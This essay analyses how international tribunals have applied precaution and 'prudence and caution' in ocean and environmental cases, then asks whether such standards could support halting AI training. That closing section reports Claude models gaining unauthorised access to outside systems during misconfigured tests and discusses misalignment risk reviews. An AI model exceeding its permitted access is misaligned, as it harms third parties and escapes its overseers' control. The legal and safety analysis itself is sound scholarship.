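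Climate change is a fairly easy test of precaution, however. The Tribunal relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, to conclude that emissions pose a high and foreseeable risk. Much of the remaining uncertainty was about how severe the effects would be in particular regions. In that respect, climate change resembles the tuna case more than the MOX dispute, in which the parties contested the danger itself. None of these advisory opinions had to apply precaution to that kind of disagreement.

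### The International Court of Justice in 2025

The UN General Assembly had asked the ICJ what international law as a whole requires of states on climate change. In its opinion of 23 July 2025, the court said that states "are required" to take appropriate preventive measures where there is reliable scientific evidence of a risk of significant harm, but only that they "should" not refrain from or delay acting where the science is uncertain (paragraph 293).

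In the next paragraph the ICJ agreed with the 2011 statement that precaution is part of due diligence. It concluded that the "precautionary approach or principle, where applicable, guides States" in determining what their duty to prevent significant harm requires. This is milder than the Tribunal's "must apply" of 2024, and the words "where applicable" leave open when states need the guidance. The court also avoided choosing between the two names by writing "approach or principle".

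In 2011 the Chamber wrote of the due diligence "of sponsoring States", meaning states that sponsor seabed mining. In 2024 and 2025 both courts ended their quotations before those words and applied the rest to all states. The extension is defensible, since the Chamber had supported its point with an order about fishing, but neither court explained it.

The statement's origin is already becoming obscure. Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law blog, considers the ICJ's agreement with the statement significant but attributes the statement to the 2024 climate opinion. The ICJ adopted the statement but not the Chamber's reading of the tuna order.

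The court did use the phrase "prudence and caution" in a different passage, though. Under paragraph 286, states should use readily available technologies that can prevent or reduce environmental harm, but if those technologies pose further risks, states "are expected to use them with prudence and caution". The court did not cite the tuna order, and it discussed precaution several paragraphs later under a separate heading. It seems to have used the words in their ordinary sense, which counts against reading them as a coded name for the precautionary principle. But the passage is part of an account of due diligence, where the Chamber had also placed the phrase in 2011.

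### Is precaution customary law now?

The advisory opinions of 2011, 2024 and 2025 all address the question, and in each the judges called another environmental duty customary.

| Opinion | Status of precaution | Duty recognised as customary |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed Disputes Chamber, 2011 | A "trend" towards custom (paragraph 135) | Environmental impact assessment |
| ITLOS, 2024 | Repeats the 2011 statement (paragraph 213) | Environmental impact assessment (paragraph 355) |
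| ICJ, 2025 | A guide to interpreting and applying other rules (paragraph 161) | Preventing significant environmental harm; cooperating to protect the environment (paragraphs 132 to 142) |

The Chamber observed that a growing number of treaties and other instruments included the precautionary approach, and that this had "initiated a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law". It thought that the mining regulations reinforced the trend, as did a remark by the ICJ in the 2010 Pulp Mills judgment that precaution may be relevant to interpreting a treaty. The Chamber did not say that the approach had already become customary law, and neither did the Tribunal when it quoted the sentence thirteen years later.

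The ICJ was equally restrained about precaution. It held that the duty to cooperate is customary law and can also guide the interpretation of other rules, citing the Tribunal's 2001 order in the MOX case among other authorities. It treated precaution only as a guide to interpreting other rules. This was still more favourable than its treatment of the "polluter pays" principle, which it left out of the applicable law.

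*Climate*, a summary by the UN's regional information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), therefore exaggerates when it reports that the precautionary principle "applies in full".

The later opinions do not recognise precaution as a customary rule of its own, but the practical difference may be small. The duty to prevent significant environmental harm is customary and binds even states that have joined no environmental treaty. If precaution is part of the diligence that this duty requires, such a state cannot ignore plausible indications that its activities will seriously harm a neighbour's environment. The later opinions give a state much less room to dismiss an uncertain risk than it had when Laing and Wolfrum wrote.

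### Does due diligence make the name unnecessary?

Japan denied that the precautionary principle was general international law, but it was undeniably a party to UNCLOS. If due diligence under the treaty requires states to take account of uncertain risks, a state in the position of Australia or New Zealand can rely on that duty without having to argue about the principle's status. Tanaka's *Resilience of UNCLOS in the Context of the Ocean-Climate Nexus* describes an "interstitial function" of due diligence, by which new scientific knowledge and new environmental norms enter the treaty. On this view, the precautionary principle takes effect through due diligence, so little is lost if a court does not mention the principle by name.

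The opposing argument is that a principle with independent legal force would not need to be applied through another duty. The 2011 opinion supports this. Where the mining regulations expressly required precaution, the Chamber listed it among the "direct obligations" that states must meet independently of their general duty to ensure compliance (paragraphs 121 and 122). Outside the regulations, it treated precaution only as part of due diligence, so the judges evidently saw a difference between the two.

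Because precaution is part of due diligence, it has the same limits. States must make an effort that depends on their capabilities, but they do not have to guarantee a result. The ICJ added that the cost of a technology may be crucial to what can reasonably be expected of a state. Even under the stringent standard of 2024, ITLOS wrote that the duty to deal with greenhouse gas pollution "does not entail the immediate cessation" of that pollution (paragraph 199). In their discussions of precaution, the judges did not adopt the strong version that Wolfrum described and Ireland wanted in 2001, which would require a state to prove that its activity was harmless.

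ITLOS wrote that due diligence can be "highly demanding" and warned against treating it as largely a matter of each state's discretion (paragraph 257). It also held that precaution may limit a state's freedom to decide that a project needs no environmental assessment (paragraph 361).

Due diligence already requires a state to take an uncertain risk seriously, so the name matters mainly to an applicant who wants the other side to bear the burden of proof. That applicant would have to find support in a treaty or persuade a court to recognise a stronger rule.

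Due diligence requires more than Principle 15 in one respect. The ICJ held that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk (paragraph 283), so a government cannot use its own ignorance as an excuse. Japan could have cited this duty to defend its experimental fishing in 1999, and a court would then have had to decide whether catching more fish from a depleted stock was a reasonable way to learn about the danger to it.

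## What naming the principle would change

An applicant that invokes the precautionary principle by name usually hopes to shift the burden of proof to its opponent. A ruling that adopted only the mild version in the Rio Declaration would not shift it, and neither does due diligence. The strong version would shift the burden and also affect how much evidence a court needs, how far ahead it looks and whether it stops an activity while experts study it.

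### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which party loses when the evidence leaves the judges undecided. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. The two are often confused in arguments about precaution, although they can have very different effects.

Suppose that, on the evidence, a new factory has a 30 per cent chance of seriously harming a neighbouring state's waters. If the neighbour must prove that serious harm is more likely than not, it loses. If a court moves the burden to the factory's government but keeps the same standard, the government must prove that serious harm is less likely than not, and the government wins. Moving the burden alone therefore changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced or too thin to support any estimate.

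The neighbour would gain more from a lower standard of proof. Mensah's test in the MOX case was a "reasonable possibility" of serious harm, which a 30 per cent chance would probably meet even with the burden still on the neighbour. Wolfrum's version of the principle changes both the burden and the standard. The government has to prove that there will be no harm at all, so even a small chance of minor damage would defeat its case. Most of the strong version's severity comes from this standard rather than from the reversed burden.

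The ICJ dealt with reversal of the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, which the two states manage under a 1975 treaty. Argentina argued that the treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove that its Orion mill would cause no significant damage. It also argued that the treaty put an equal burden on both states, with Uruguay having to show that the mill was harmless and Argentina that it was harmful. Uruguay replied that only an explicit treaty provision could reverse the burden, and that a reversal would make no difference anyway because Argentina's case was so weak.

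The International Court of Justice (2010) rejected both of Argentina's arguments. It held that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty, but that this did not mean the approach "operates as a reversal of the burden of proof" (paragraph 164). The court kept the ordinary rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, but softened it a little by expecting a respondent to help provide evidence in its possession.

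That judgment is hard to reconcile with Wolfrum's statement, nine years earlier, that reversal of the burden of proof was the one generally agreed consequence of the principle. But the court was interpreting one river treaty, and it denied only that reversal follows automatically from precaution, so a treaty could still provide for it expressly.

The outcome also shows how hard it can be for an applicant to prove a breach of due diligence. The International Court of Justice's press release *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010) reports that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to cooperate but not its substantive duties to protect the environment. Cariboni (2010), in *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*, quotes the finding that there was "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had acted without the required diligence. So a state may have a duty to take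 uncertain risks seriously, but its opponent has to prove that it did not, and the word "conclusive" suggests that the proof must be strong.

In *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, one of the court's own judges argued that it had missed an opportunity. Both states had invoked environmental principles, including precaution, and he could not understand why the court "preferred not to dwell upon them". His complaint is fair up to a point, since the court explained one thing that precaution does not do but wrote very little about what it does.

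Scholars have not treated reversing the burden of proof as settled either. Ambrus (2012), in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof*, describes a shift in the burden as one interpretation of the principle among others. Foster (2011), in *Reversing the burden of proof to give effect to the precautionary principle*, argues that the inherent powers of international courts may include reversing the burden where sound justice requires it. She accepts that this seems to conflict with the need for certain rules of proof and with the presumption that states obey international law. But she argues that procedural fairness and the protection of health and the environment can sometimes outweigh the important aim of finding the true facts.

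Under Foster's argument, courts might have the power to reverse the burden of proof but no duty to do so, so a court could name the principle and still leave the burden where it was. To limit the damage from mistakes, Foster's *Science and the Precautionary Principle in International Courts and Tribunals* also proposes a new proceeding in which a court could, in exceptional cases, reassess a ruling after important scientific discoveries. A state that lost because it could not prove safety could then return with better evidence. Courts can already do something similar with temporary orders under Article 290, which they may change or revoke when circumstances change. That makes reversing the burden less drastic in a temporary order than in a final judgment, although Wolfrum thought precaution did not belong in temporary orders.

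### Land reclamation in the Johor Strait

Malaysia had tried the same argument about the burden of proof seven years before the Pulp Mills judgment. Singapore was reclaiming land from the narrow strait between the two countries, at Tuas and around the island of Pulau Tekong. Malaysia began arbitration in July 2003, then asked ITLOS to make Singapore suspend the works near the boundary, provide information about them, give Malaysia an opportunity to comment, and negotiate. It accused Singapore of breaching the precautionary principle as well as many UNCLOS articles, so the judges again faced a claim that named the principle.

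Malaysia relied on four reports that predicted changes in currents, sediment and coastal erosion. Singapore dismissed them as speculative desk studies and simulations without proper field data, and said none of them identified harm in the short period that mattered. It argued that the precautionary principle does not apply where studies indicate that no serious harm is foreseeable. Malaysia had also acted late, since construction at Pulau Tekong had begun in November 2000. By the hearing, structures marked out nearly the whole area, and most of the remaining work was infilling.

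The Tribunal made its order on 8 October 2003, one day before the latest date for forming the arbitral tribunal. It did not suspend Singapore's reclamation works. In recital 99 it wrote that "prudence and caution require" the two states to set up ways of exchanging information, assessing the risks and dealing with them. In the operative part, it required the states to appoint independent experts, who had a year to study the effects of the reclamation and were to report early on a section of the Pulau Tekong project called Area D. It also directed Singapore not to carry out the works in ways that might cause serious harm to the marine environment or irreparable prejudice to Malaysia's rights.

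In his separate opinion, Judge Chandrasekhara Rao (2003) used the same "reasonable possibility" test as Mensah. Malaysia had argued that in environmental cases the burden lies on the state whose conduct is in question. He replied that, even if this were right, Singapore had produced material indicating that serious harm was unlikely before the arbitrators could act, and Malaysia had not seriously challenged that material.

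For him, then, reversing the burden would have changed nothing. This is what we would expect from the factory example, because Singapore had to show only that serious harm was unlikely in a short period. If he had required proof that the works would cause no harm at all, Singapore's material might well not have been enough.

The direction to Singapore comes closer to a binding precautionary duty than recital 77 of the tuna order does, because it is in the operative part and covers methods that only "might" cause serious harm. *Declaration of Judge Anderson* (2003) describes it as a standard for Singapore's conduct, with wording taken from Article 290 and from the ICJ's 1973 order on French nuclear tests. But Singapore still had to work out, with the experts' help, which methods it must avoid. Anderson doubted that such guidance needed to be binding, because Singapore had already made commitments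 to the Tribunal and he thought the judges should presume that it would keep them.

Judges who voted for the order emphasised different things about what could happen while the experts worked. Chandrasekhara Rao thought the order accepted Singapore's position that any suspension should come only after an objective study had proved adverse effects. Hossain and Oxman (2003), the judges whom Malaysia and Singapore had chosen, emphasised the consultations on Area D. The two governments were to agree promptly on temporary measures there, "including suspension or adjustment", to keep the infilling from undermining Singapore's ability to honour its commitments.

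One of those commitments was to re-examine the works if the evidence of harm proved compelling, and to suspend them if necessary. The consultations were therefore meant to allow the works to be changed or suspended later. They did not stop the infilling in the meantime, and in *MFA Spokesman's Comments on Judgement*, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs welcomed a ruling that allowed "all our reclamation works to continue".

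The strong version of the principle would have required Singapore to stop the works until the study showed they were safe. The order let it continue until somebody had a good reason to stop it. For a project with a fixed timetable, that difference may matter more than anything the experts find.

### New wells off Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire

In 2015 an applicant did obtain a partial halt, but not on environmental grounds. Ghana had authorised oil operations in an area that Côte d'Ivoire also claimed, and the two states had taken their maritime boundary dispute to a special chamber of ITLOS. The chamber's five judges would decide the case themselves rather than leave it to an arbitral tribunal, so they could consider what might happen at any time before their final judgment. Côte d'Ivoire wanted Ghana to suspend all its oil exploration and production in the disputed area.

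Côte d'Ivoire's environmental argument failed. According to ITLOS's summary of the order, the special chamber found too little evidence that Ghana's activities created "an imminent risk of serious harm". The chamber added that the risk of such harm was nonetheless "of great concern", and that both states should "act with prudence and caution" to prevent that harm (paragraphs 67 to 72).

The phrase "prudence and caution" came soon after a finding that Côte d'Ivoire had not proved its environmental claim. This makes it harder to read the phrase as another name for the precautionary principle, because a court applying that principle would be expected to explain why uncertainty did not help Côte d'Ivoire. The finding fits better with reading the phrase as a duty of due diligence, since a state can have a duty to be careful even when the evidence is too weak for a court to stop its activities.

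Côte d'Ivoire did better on its rights to the seabed, which the chamber found plausible. Drilling changes the seabed permanently, and no payment could restore it if the area turned out to belong to Côte d'Ivoire. The chamber therefore ordered Ghana to ensure that no new drilling took place. It let work continue under strict monitoring where Ghana had already drilled, because a suspension would be very expensive and idle equipment might deteriorate and endanger the sea. It also ordered both states to take all necessary steps to prevent serious harm to the marine environment.

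The point about idle equipment is a problem for any version of precaution that simply favours stopping. If both continuing and stopping carry an uncertain risk of pollution, the principle does not determine which risk a court should accept. Stopping can also delay work that a state turns out to have been entitled to do. Ghana put off new wells for more than two years before the chamber's final judgment in 2017, which drew a boundary close to the line Ghana had claimed and so left it most of the waters in question.

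### Did the phrase or the agreed facts predict a stop?

The four orders make a small sample, but they allow a rough comparison.

| Order | What the parties agreed | Place of "prudence and caution" | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern bluefin tuna, 1999 | The stock was severely depleted, at its lowest level in history | Recital 77 ("should") | Catch limits, with experimental catches normally counted against them |
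| MOX plant, 2001 | Neither the state of the Irish Sea nor the plant's effect on it | Recital 84 ("require") | Consultation, information and monitoring, while the plant opened |
| Johor Strait, 2003 | A joint study, but not that the works did harm | Recital 99 ("require") | Expert study and consultation, no suspension, a direction to Singapore to avoid serious harm |
| Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire, 2015 | Ghana was operating in an area both claimed, but not that this threatened the sea | Recital 72 ("should") | No new drilling, with existing operations continuing under monitoring |

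"Prudence and caution" appears in all four orders, so it cannot explain why two of them restricted an activity and two did not. It also appears in a fifth order, ITLOS's *The M/V "Louisa" Case* (2010), about a ship that Spain had detained. The Tribunal refused every measure the applicant wanted, a result that the International Law Observer blog post *Response to the Request for Provisional Measures in the M/V Louisa Case* (2010) called "pretty insipid". The special chamber took its wording from the Louisa order in 2015.

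The Tribunal did not use stronger verbs for stricter measures. It wrote that prudence and caution "require" something when it was asking for cooperation, but used the weaker "should" in both of the orders that restricted an activity. This makes sense, since it is easier to insist that governments exchange information than that they give up fish or oil.

Whether the parties agreed on the facts predicts the results better. The Tribunal capped tuna catches when the parties accepted that the tuna were in danger, but in the Irish Sea and Johor Strait cases, where the parties disputed the danger, the work continued. The ITLOS registry's press release on the tuna order, *Tribunal Prescribes Provisional Measures*, begins its account of the reasoning with the parties' agreement that the stock was severely depleted.

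Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire fits this pattern only if the pattern includes facts that are obvious without a scientific study. The parties did not agree that drilling threatened the sea, but a new well clearly makes a lasting hole in the seabed. The chamber could identify irreparable harm to Côte d'Ivoire's claimed rights without resolving any dispute about pollution. A better prediction might therefore be that the judges restrict an activity when they can identify the harm without choosing between experts.

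Timing is another possible explanation. The special chamber's judgment was more than two years away, while the Tribunal in the Johor case expected the arbitrators to take over almost at once. Malaysia might have done better if it had gone to court when the first structures went up. There are too few cases to separate the effect of timing from the effect of agreed facts.

### Must the parties agree about the danger?

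None of the four orders requires the parties to agree about the danger before a court can stop an activity, but Wolfrum's opinion in the MOX case implies something close to that requirement. He wrote that a future event need not be certain and that "probability is sufficient". He also thought that evaluating the documents both sides had submitted would exceed the Tribunal's limited powers at that stage. If judges may not weigh competing documents, they can hardly find that harm is probable unless the respondent admits the facts that make it probable.

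Such a rule would give a respondent a reason to admit nothing. If Japan had disputed the depletion of the tuna stock as well as its recent trend, the legal case against it would have been weaker, even though the fish would have been no safer. Precaution would then apply only where both governments already accepted the danger, which is where it is least needed.

Later practice does not support such a strict limit. Chandrasekhara Rao examined the material from both sides in the Johor case, and the special chamber assessed Côte d'Ivoire's evidence before finding it insufficient. Judges can evidently consider disputed evidence when making a temporary order without deciding the whole case. They still need some evidence of substance, and short hearings favour facts that are easy to establish.

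Naming the principle would help most when evidence is credible but contested. Under the mild version, a judge who found a credible threat of serious or irreversible damage could not refuse an order merely because experts disagreed about the threat. A judge who was only being cautious, as Treves recommended, might reach the same result but would not have to, and the losing side would have no such rule to cite.

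### Stopping a project without precaution

An applicant can sometimes stop a project without proving harm or relying on precaution. The river treaty in the Pulp Mills case required a state planning works to notify its neighbour and, if the neighbour objected, to negotiate for up to 180 days. The International Court of Justice held that Uruguay could not authorise or build the mills during that process, because the negotiations would otherwise have no purpose. It found that Uruguay had breached the treaty by authorising the mills before the process ended.

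Malaysia made much the same complaint in August 2003, when it told Singapore that they could not negotiate meaningfully while the reclamation went ahead "with all speed". ITLOS ordered the two governments to consult but let the work continue, as it had in the MOX case. UNCLOS also contains duties to cooperate, but it doesn't set fixed periods for notification and negotiation as the river treaty does, so the Tribunal had less basis for an automatic pause.

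The pause required by the river treaty was also temporary. Once negotiations had failed in February 2006, Uruguay could build "at its own risk", even though the case was before the court. Wolfrum had taken a similar view of the United Kingdom's decision to open the MOX plant. Still, a state that wants time to examine its neighbour's project may gain more from a precise notification clause than from a general statement that precaution applies, since the clause applies before anyone has produced evidence of harm.

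### The readings side by side

The table compares the three readings of the tuna order and the 2011 due diligence reading with the strong version of the precautionary principle that Ireland wanted in the MOX case.

| Reading | Who must prove what | Evidence needed | Period that counts | Usual relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Tribunal applied precaution without naming it | The applicant shows a threat, and scientific doubt is then no defence | A credible threat of serious harm | The activity must be imminent, but the harm can come later | Limits on the activity |
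| The Tribunal withheld endorsement | The applicant proves its case in the ordinary way | Probable harm, shown mainly by agreed facts | Until the arbitrators can act | Cooperation, with a stop only where the danger is common ground |
| Caution belongs to every temporary order | The applicant, but without full proof | Relevant evidence, even if inconclusive | The wait for arbitration, in which a step in a longer decline can count | Whatever keeps the facts from changing, until the final decision at most |
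| Precaution is part of due diligence | The applicant shows that the state neglected a risk | Plausible indications of risk | As long as the activity lasts | Assessment, monitoring and appropriate precautions |
| The strong principle, by name | The respondent proves that the activity is harmless | The applicant only has to raise a risk | Until the respondent proves safety | Suspension |

Most of the rows lead to similar results in the decided cases. In the Johor dispute, Malaysia's reports were too weak on the relevant period to satisfy Treves or Chandrasekhara Rao, and a judge applying the mild version of precaution could reasonably have found no credible threat. Only the last row clearly leads to a suspension. In the tuna case, the parties agreed that the stock was depleted, so catch limits were easy to justify on almost any reading.

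The same judge can also accept different rows for different purposes. Chandrasekhara Rao required proof of urgency in 2003 but joined the Chamber's unanimous opinion on plausible indications of risk in 2011. Wolfrum did much the same after his MOX opinion.

### A case that would decide between them

A ruling could show which reading is right only if it had no simpler explanation. The parties would have to dispute the danger itself, with no agreed quota to enforce and no disputed seabed to preserve. The applicant would need credible but inconclusive evidence about the right period, and the respondent must not have offered assurances that the court could rely on. One of the parties would also have to invoke the principle by name, as Ireland and Malaysia did.

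Suppose a state plans to release a new chemical at sea, and competent scientists disagree about whether it will destroy a neighbour's fishery. If the Tribunal refused to act because the danger was in dispute, it would be following Wolfrum. If it stopped the release because the state had failed to prove the chemical harmless, it would have adopted the strong principle, whatever name it used. If it let the release go ahead but ordered that the chemical be tested and the results shared, the order would fit due diligence and closely resemble those of 2001 and 2003.

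If the Tribunal temporarily stopped the release on the neighbour's inconclusive evidence, its order would be harder to interpret. It could mean that a precautionary rule binds states, or only that judges are careful while a case is pending. The Tribunal would have to explain which it meant, and it gave very few reasons for its orders in 1999 and 2001.

A final judgment would be a better test, because the Tribunal no longer needs to keep the facts unchanged once it decides the case. If it held that a state had broken the law by going ahead despite an uncertain danger, and no harm had yet occurred, judicial caution could not explain the result. The Tribunal would still have to show whether the breach lay in neglecting a plausible risk or in failing to prove safety. Its 2024 climate opinion would help an applicant, but in that opinion the judges did not have to decide which side loses when experts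 disagree.

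## Whether such a standard could support an order to halt AI training

When ITLOS called for "prudence and caution" in 1999, UNCLOS already obliged Australia, Japan and New Zealand to conserve the tuna and cooperate over it, and gave the Tribunal power to hear the request. The phrase affected how the three states should carry out those duties, but it did not create any duty or jurisdiction. A government that wanted to stop the training of an AI system in another country would have to find a legal duty and a court with jurisdiction before a judge could consider how much caution was appropriate.

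To train an AI model, a developer adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well, often using many thousands of specialised chips over several months. An order to stop or suspend training could conceivably be based on UNCLOS, on the customary duty to prevent harm to other states, or on a future treaty.

### UNCLOS and the customary duty to prevent harm

UNCLOS is a poor basis for such an order. ITLOS has treated greenhouse gas emissions as marine pollution since its 2024 opinion, so a coastal state could perhaps bring a training run under the treaty if the data centre runs on gas. But that case would be about emissions, and the developer could answer it by buying cleaner power and training the same model. A state might also argue that a dangerous AI system could one day harm the sea, among other things, but the Tribunal would still need a dispute about a duty in UNCLOS before it could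 order anything. The United States, where several leading AI companies are based, has never joined the treaty.

The customary duty to prevent harm is a better fit. The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion concerned harm to the environment, but its 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, is broader. The court held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A government could well be in breach if it knows that a company on its territory is training a system likely to break into foreign computer networks and does nothing.

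Governments now have some evidence of that kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. These incidents are better evidence for supervising tests than for halting training, since a correct configuration would have prevented them. But one involved an early version of a model, so testing can be dangerous before a developer has a finished product.

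Even a good claim under customary law needs a court that can hear it. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, either in advance or for that case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has no such acceptance in force. The UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, and no state could block the request by refusing consent. The judges might advise that due diligence applies to AI training, but they could not order anyone to stop.

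### The argument from precaution and its opponents

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to regulate AI under the precautionary principle, because AI might cause human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists, but they think the principle is meant for exactly this situation, because proof may arrive too late to be useful. They compare it with the position of small island states in the 1991 climate negotiations, when Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

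Their most contested claim is that precaution applies beyond the environment. They point out that environmental law developed partly to protect human life, and that treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety already apply precaution to health, so they conclude that precaution is a general principle of international law. But they also cite authorities against this view. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that the principle's scope in general international law was "restricted to the environment", and in 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body thought that the principle still lacked an authoritative formulation outside environmental law. A few months after their article appeared, the ICJ treated precaution only as a guide to applying other rules.

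Many of the decisions they rely on also concern a government defending its own restrictions. In a dispute over asbestos, for example, the WTO Appellate Body held that a state setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. This would help a government defend its own AI restrictions against a trade complaint, but it does not follow that the government could make another state adopt them.

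Druzin and colleagues make modest use of "prudence and caution". They quote the MOX order to show that caution can require states to cooperate against irreversible threats, and infer that states should cooperate over AI. That is a fair reading of the order, which let the nuclear plant open on schedule while the governments held talks.

They go further and think it logical to place the burden of proof on AI developers, who should fully understand the threat from their systems before selling them. They borrow this reasoning from Judge Weeramantry, who argued in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests that the party causing a danger may hold most of the information about it. Yet they concede that a reversed burden "has not yet received sufficient international support". Another limit is that their version would apply when a developer puts a product on the market, after training. A company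 could train a dangerous model and use it internally without ever selling it.

Opponents of precaution argue that it would mean losing some of AI's benefits. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argued in 2022 that these benefits were certain, while experts had reached no consensus that AI posed an existential risk. He wanted regulators to wait until they knew more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued in 2019 that precautionary policies based on exaggerated fears would slow innovation and economic growth. The argument about lost benefits is serious, and Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration allows for it by requiring only cost-effective measures. McGinnis's argument for waiting is weaker because, under Principle 15, uncertainty is no excuse for delay once there is a serious threat, though he would presumably reply that nobody has shown such a threat.

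Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) contains the best-known objection, that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". A pause in AI training might delay a medical discovery, so a rule against all uncertain harm would forbid both the training and the pause. But Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and wants governments to choose the least costly way to provide it. Druzin and colleagues reasonably cite Sunstein in support of regulating AI. It is less clear that he would support a halt, since independent testing might provide much of the same safety at lower cost.

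They acknowledge that finding a tribunal with jurisdiction could be difficult, so they turn to the right to life, which human rights courts can already enforce. These courts deal mainly with a state's duties to people within its own jurisdiction. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend that jurisdiction when six young people in Portugal complained about the emissions of 32 other countries. State A's citizens would probably face the same obstacle if they complained about training in State B.

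### What the published treaty drafts contain

A new treaty could provide both the duty and the court. The Council of Europe adopted a binding convention on AI in 2024, but it requires states only to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI. Private researchers have proposed much stricter agreements, most of which rely on how much computation a developer uses in training. These proposals count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

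*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. The forum post *New AI safety treaty paper out* announces a milder proposal, which would require rigorous oversight and audits above such a threshold. Under that proposal, a halt would presumably depend on what the auditors found.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, wants to stop AI development well before it produces superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers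 had put proper safeguards in place. The proposed agreement's fifteen articles begin with a prohibition modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries a similar text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law. Article I forbids activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI" (artificial superintelligence). This puts precautionary reasoning in the duty itself, so a judge would not have to infer it from a recital. But the uncertainty is only about timing. The preamble treats the danger as settled, and any state that joined the treaty would accept that, much as the three fishing states accepted that the tuna stock was depleted.

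*Article II* comes closest to a rule on proof. Under it, unauthorised development above the treaty's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An accuser would have to prove that the developer exceeded a limit without permission, but not what the developer intended or how dangerous the model was. The article provides no way to rebut the assumption.

This is severe, but it avoids much of Wolfrum's worry that relief would become automatic, because an accuser needs more than a plausible fear. Inspectors can determine whether a training run exceeded a given number of operations without agreeing about the risk of extinction.

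The draft's counterpart to Article 290 is an emergency power in Article III. The head of a new international agency could change the computation limits immediately if "inaction poses a security risk". The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's fifteen-member Executive Council approved it, by consensus if possible or, after 24 hours, by simple majority. Article 290 requires a court to hear both sides first, while this power lets one official act alone. The official would be changing a general limit rather than the rights of two parties, but setting that limit below the size of a current training run would have much the same effect as ordering the run to stop. Article III doesn't specify how probable or serious the security risk must be.

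### A request for 90 days

How the tuna order is read matters most when a treaty is less precise. Suppose States A and B have joined a treaty that obliges each to prevent AI training on its territory from causing serious harm to the other. The treaty copies Article 290, including the urgency requirement in paragraph 5, but has no computation limit and no rule on proof. A company in State B is running a large training run with six months left. An arbitral tribunal will take 90 days to form, and State A asks a standing court to suspend the run until the tribunal is in place.

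State A's evidence might resemble what METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

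In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment efforts. They did not think the company's report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

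State B would quote the review's best guess, and State A would quote the rest of the review. Both could also criticize the review, which Jurkovic and colleagues call relatively lightweight and which they based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A more important limitation is that the review covers models that existed in July, whereas State A wants to stop the training of a new one. The reviewers' reasoning helps State A. If the old models were safe mainly because they could not do much damage, a more capable successor would lose some of that protection. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. State A could fairly argue that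 a low rating for the July models is weak evidence about next spring's models.

### How each reading would decide it

The table gives the likely result if the court accepts evidence of this kind.

| Reading of the tuna order | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Tribunal applied precaution without naming it | A limit on the run, possibly a suspension | The threat is arguably credible, and doubt is no defence |
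| The Tribunal withheld endorsement | Exchange of information | The parties dispute the danger, and the best guess is that it is low |
| Caution belongs to every temporary order (Treves) | Exchange of information, or a suspension with better evidence | The review does not cover this run or these 90 days |
| Caution belongs to every temporary order (Mensah) | Strictly nothing, though he voted for consultation in 2001 | No reasonable possibility of serious harm before the arbitrators can act |
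| Precaution is part of due diligence | Testing, monitoring and exchange of information | The review gives plausible indications of risk |
| The strong principle, by name | Suspension with no clear end | State B cannot prove the model harmless |

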